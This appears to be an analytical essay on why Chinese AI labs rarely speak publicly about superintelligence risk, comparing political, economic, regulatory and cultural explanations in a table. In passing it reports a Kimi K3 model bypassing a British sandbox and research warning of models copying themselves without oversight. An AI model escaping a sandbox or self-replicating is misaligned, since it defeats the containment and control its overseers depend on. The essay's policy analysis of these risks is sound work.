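Moonshot had the best opportunity to speak. In August, researchers said that its Kimi K3 model had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that bypass sandboxes. Moonshot could have repeated the official's language, but it did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident. Any company might avoid questions about an embarrassing fault, so this is weak evidence about silence on superintelligence, but it does show that official language is not enough to get a lab to speak.

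A better test of whether political risk explains the founders' silence is just beginning. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and on 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A Chinese founder who raised loss of control would now be discussing something on his own government's agenda. If founders start raising it in 2027, political risk will look like a much better explanation for their earlier silence, and if they stay quiet, it will look like a worse one.

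### Little to gain from speaking

Anthropic's warnings appeal to recruits who worry about AI, and some of those recruits come from a community that donors have funded for many years. China has hardly any such community. In San Francisco or London, worrying about AI can be a well-paid career, but in China it is "more of a hobby", according to a ChinaTalk essay on funding. A graduate who cares about the subject has no obvious options beyond some poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs.

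ChinaTalk attributes this mainly to money and law. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. That 27-fold difference is far larger than the gap in billionaires' wealth, since American billionaires together have about four times as much as Chinese ones. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, mostly to established causes such as health and education. In the United States, 67% came from individuals, who can support unusual causes more easily than companies can.

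Two 2016 laws narrow the options further. The Charity Law places charitable work under Communist Party leadership. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. One researcher found that many Chinese non-profits got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad before the law, and the same share from within China a few years after it. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. Very little of that could reach an independent group in Beijing, even if the donors wanted to send it.

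The state funds most of the AI safety research in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese safety research, but it also builds models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes began in February 2025 as a network of people already working at universities and state bodies. Researchers at these institutions can do serious work, but the independent safety movement has hardly any members, so AI labs do not need to impress it.

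The public and investors also give a lab little reason to talk. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, described a survey from after ChatGPT appeared. It suggested that the Chinese public saw a possible existential risk from AGI but still wanted companies to develop it, because people thought the risk was largely controllable. A founder who warned them would be describing a problem they expected somebody to handle. Investors may respond badly to such warnings. In Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasts China with the United States, where she thinks companies publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money.

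In the signalling example, this is a low value of B, the benefit of speaking.

The best source for this explanation, a ChinaTalk essay, also contains evidence against it. The essayist met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. A lab that offered the only well-paid safety jobs in the country could choose among them with little competition. The labs may also be partly responsible for the low reward, because graduates have few safety jobs to go to when the richest employers create none.

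If Chinese labs are silent because talking about safety brings them little reward, they should behave differently abroad than if they are following a low-profile norm. Moonshot lists globalization among its goals, and Alibaba sells cloud services to foreign companies that may ask hard questions about safety. If rewards matter, these firms should say more about safety in English than in Chinese, and more when recruiting in California than in Hangzhou. If the silence comes from a norm about how founders behave, they should be about as quiet in both languages. Comparing their Chinese and English job advertisements and model cards would be an easy way to see which explanation is closer to the truth.

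### Reporting to officials instead of the public

American labs publish safety frameworks partly because they face few binding rules. A Chinese company has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before releasing a public chatbot, and may then feel that it has done its duty.

The companies take the regulator seriously. In 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while it finished its rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August. During a visit in the summer of 2026, Samm Sacks heard from many companies that were anxious about a new regulation on AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Some had removed their agents from app stores to be sure of complying. Firms that remove products over a rule about companions would probably produce a plan for controlling advanced AI if the regulator required one.

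They also have private ways to discuss safety. Tse said that technology and policy circles are closely intertwined in all of China's AI centres, while he sees a wide cultural gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. His organisation helps leading AI companies write safety frameworks, joins committees that set national standards and advises government bodies. An engineer worried about loss of control can therefore raise the concern with people who write the rules without the public hearing about it.

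Legal liability may also discourage publication. Samm Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. If a company had published a bad test result, an injured customer could more easily show that it knew of the danger. This motive is a guess, and American companies face lawsuits too, but it would explain why a firm might share a result with officials and no one else.

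Officials have asked for little on superintelligence. Most of the required tests concern political and social content, and the framework that discusses loss of control is voluntary. If the regulator has never requested a lab's plan for superintelligence, reporting that plan to the regulator cannot be the reason for the lab's public silence. Having a regulator also does not prevent a company from speaking to the public. Anthropic, for example, helped shape California's safety law and still publishes its own warnings.

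Confidence in the state may explain some of the silence. In *The New York Times*, Lily Kuo imagined that Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible (republished in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, 2026). A founder who believes this would work can leave the worst cases to the government. But Chinese labs release open-weight models that people run all over the world, and Beijing cannot shut down copies in other countries.

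If this explanation is right, disclosure should follow the rules. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. If it requires tests for loss of control, all the labs should run them at about the same time, and if it requires publication, they should publish readily. If the low-profile norm explains the silence instead, they should publish as little as the standard allows.

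SemiAnalysis's data could provide another test, since they include research models, many of which may never have needed a filing for public use. If labs are quiet because they have already told the regulator, research models should come with more published safety results than products do. The comparison would have to account for the fact that researchers like to publish anyway.

### Six to nine months behind

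Some engineers at leading Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that they still trail the Americans by months or more, and that a threat to human existence looks distant. Mint reported that the apocalypse feels to them like a rich country's problem. Zilan Qian told the newspaper that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating how their work affects society. That is also a cultural cause of silence, but it is unrelated to avoiding attention.

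The engineers are right that they trail, though estimates of the gap vary:

- 80,000 Hours puts it at about six and a half months, and American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's.
- Mozilla's estimate in September was three to six months for open-weight models. By November the gap might have grown to as much as nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which blames tighter chip rules and American defences against copying.
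- Tencent admits in its own documents that it is behind in research mathematics and long programming tasks, OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports.

The gap also depends on how a test is run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, OhmyNews reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8. When both could search and run code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6. Agents use tools, so Chinese labs may be closer to American labs on the dangers that come from agents than their engineers think.

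Even a nine-month gap is too short to make the danger remote. If Amodei was right that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and Chinese labs stayed six to nine months behind, those labs would have such agents 12 to 21 months after he wrote. Anyone who thinks the danger is remote must either disagree with Amodei about the technology or expect the gap to grow much wider.

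Some warning signs have already appeared in Chinese models. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested two of DeepSeek's 2025 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British sandbox. Engineers at DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore had something concrete to discuss.

The history of American labs is a bigger problem for this explanation. Altman gave his warning in 2015, before OpenAI had built anything close to superhuman AI, and OpenAI announced its superalignment team when its best models were far weaker than DeepSeek's are now. The Americans spoke up even though they were far from superintelligence. Chinese labs might still be quiet because they are behind the leader, since a lab in second place can hope to copy the leader's solution, as Chorzempa told Thompson the Chinese labs do. The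 American record therefore counts more against the belief that the danger is remote than against the belief that it is "the leaders' problem."

If distance from the frontier explains the silence, Chinese labs should talk more about danger when they are closest to it, and they should be as calm in private as in public. If the low-profile norm explains it, people at the labs should worry in private without saying so publicly. The timing so far gives little support to the distance explanation. China looked closest to catching up in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and Liang reacted by no longer giving interviews. DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, when the gap seemed to be widening.

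### Five explanations against five observations

The table shows how well the low-profile norm and rival explanations fit five observations about Chinese labs. "Expected" means the explanation predicts the observation, and "unexpected" means the observation counts against it.

| Observation | Low-profile norm | Political risk | Weak rewards | Regulator as audience | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
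| Liang discusses self-improving AI with investors for hours and never its dangers | Unexpected | Neutral | Expected | Neutral | Expected |
| DeepSeek reportedly tests for severe risks but does not publish the results | Neutral | Expected | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |
| Executives make grand claims about AI's power without safety claims | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | Neutral | Neutral |
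| Some start-ups disclose more than large firms | Neutral | Expected | Neutral | Unexpected | Neutral |
| One lab adopts official language on loss of control, and most do not | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Expected | Neutral |

Liang's meeting with investors is the most useful evidence for telling the low-profile norm apart from a belief that the danger is remote. The norm restrains what people say in public, so a worried founder should have spoken a little more freely in private. A founder who thought the danger was remote would have had no worry to reveal, and the record seems consistent with that. The meeting doesn't count for or against political risk as an explanation, because state investors may have been listening but Liang was not especially guarded. Weak rewards for discussing safety could also explain the silence, since founders gain little by voicing worry to investors, so the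 meeting cannot show that Liang had no worries.

The unpublished evaluation, however, is evidence against indifference, since a lab that considered severe risks remote, or left them to the Americans, would have little reason to run such tests. The regulator explanation fits well because DeepSeek may have run the tests for officials or shown them the results. The low-profile norm gets a neutral mark because publishing a dry table of results would not break it, but publishing a frightening result might have brought the attention that DeepSeek avoids. This row depends on one anonymous source, so it should carry less weight than the others.

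Grand claims about AGI are the strongest evidence against a low-profile norm as the reason for silence, because Eddie Wu and Tang Jie broke that norm in front of large audiences and still left out the dangers. Political risk and weak rewards could both explain why they made bold promises without warnings, since officials and investors welcome promises of AGI more than warnings about it. The evidence is neutral on whether companies are silent because they think superintelligence is far off. That belief would explain why the speakers were calm, but Zhipu would be unlikely to seek billions of dollars for a self-training model if it thought self-improvement was a remote prospect.

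Of these observations, the difference between start-ups and large firms has the weakest support. DeepSeek published a risk policy, and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire while Alibaba did not. But two other start-ups, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclose very little, and SemiAnalysis's percentages can't be used to rank companies. If the difference is real, it is consistent with political risk, because Alibaba went through the crackdown that began in 2020 and has more to lose. The regulator explanation is a poor fit because the same filing rules apply to every company with a public chatbot.

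Counting the marks in this table would overstate the support for the weak-rewards explanation. It predicts silence almost anywhere that firms gain little by speaking, so it is hard to contradict and is easily marked "expected". Comparing English and Chinese statements would test it more severely than any row in the table.

No single explanation fits both the calm founder and the lab that tests for self-replication, but more than one can be true. Liang may think the danger is remote while some of his staff run the tests that officials want to see. The belief that the danger is far off and the weak rewards for speaking about it can also reinforce each other. A lab that holds this belief creates no safety jobs, so no community of safety researchers forms around it, and the next lab has nobody to impress by speaking.

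Political risk and the low-profile norm are the hardest pair to separate, because fear of officials may sustain the norm. Founders who watched Jack Ma disappear from public view in 2020 had an obvious reason to keep quiet. Those who started companies later may have copied the habit without sharing the fear, and would then call it modesty or good taste. In that case, a friendlier government would not end the silence quickly. The order in which people began to speak could help show whether fear sustains the norm. If it does, founders with no memory of the crackdown should speak first, and the executives of Alibaba and Tencent should be among the last.
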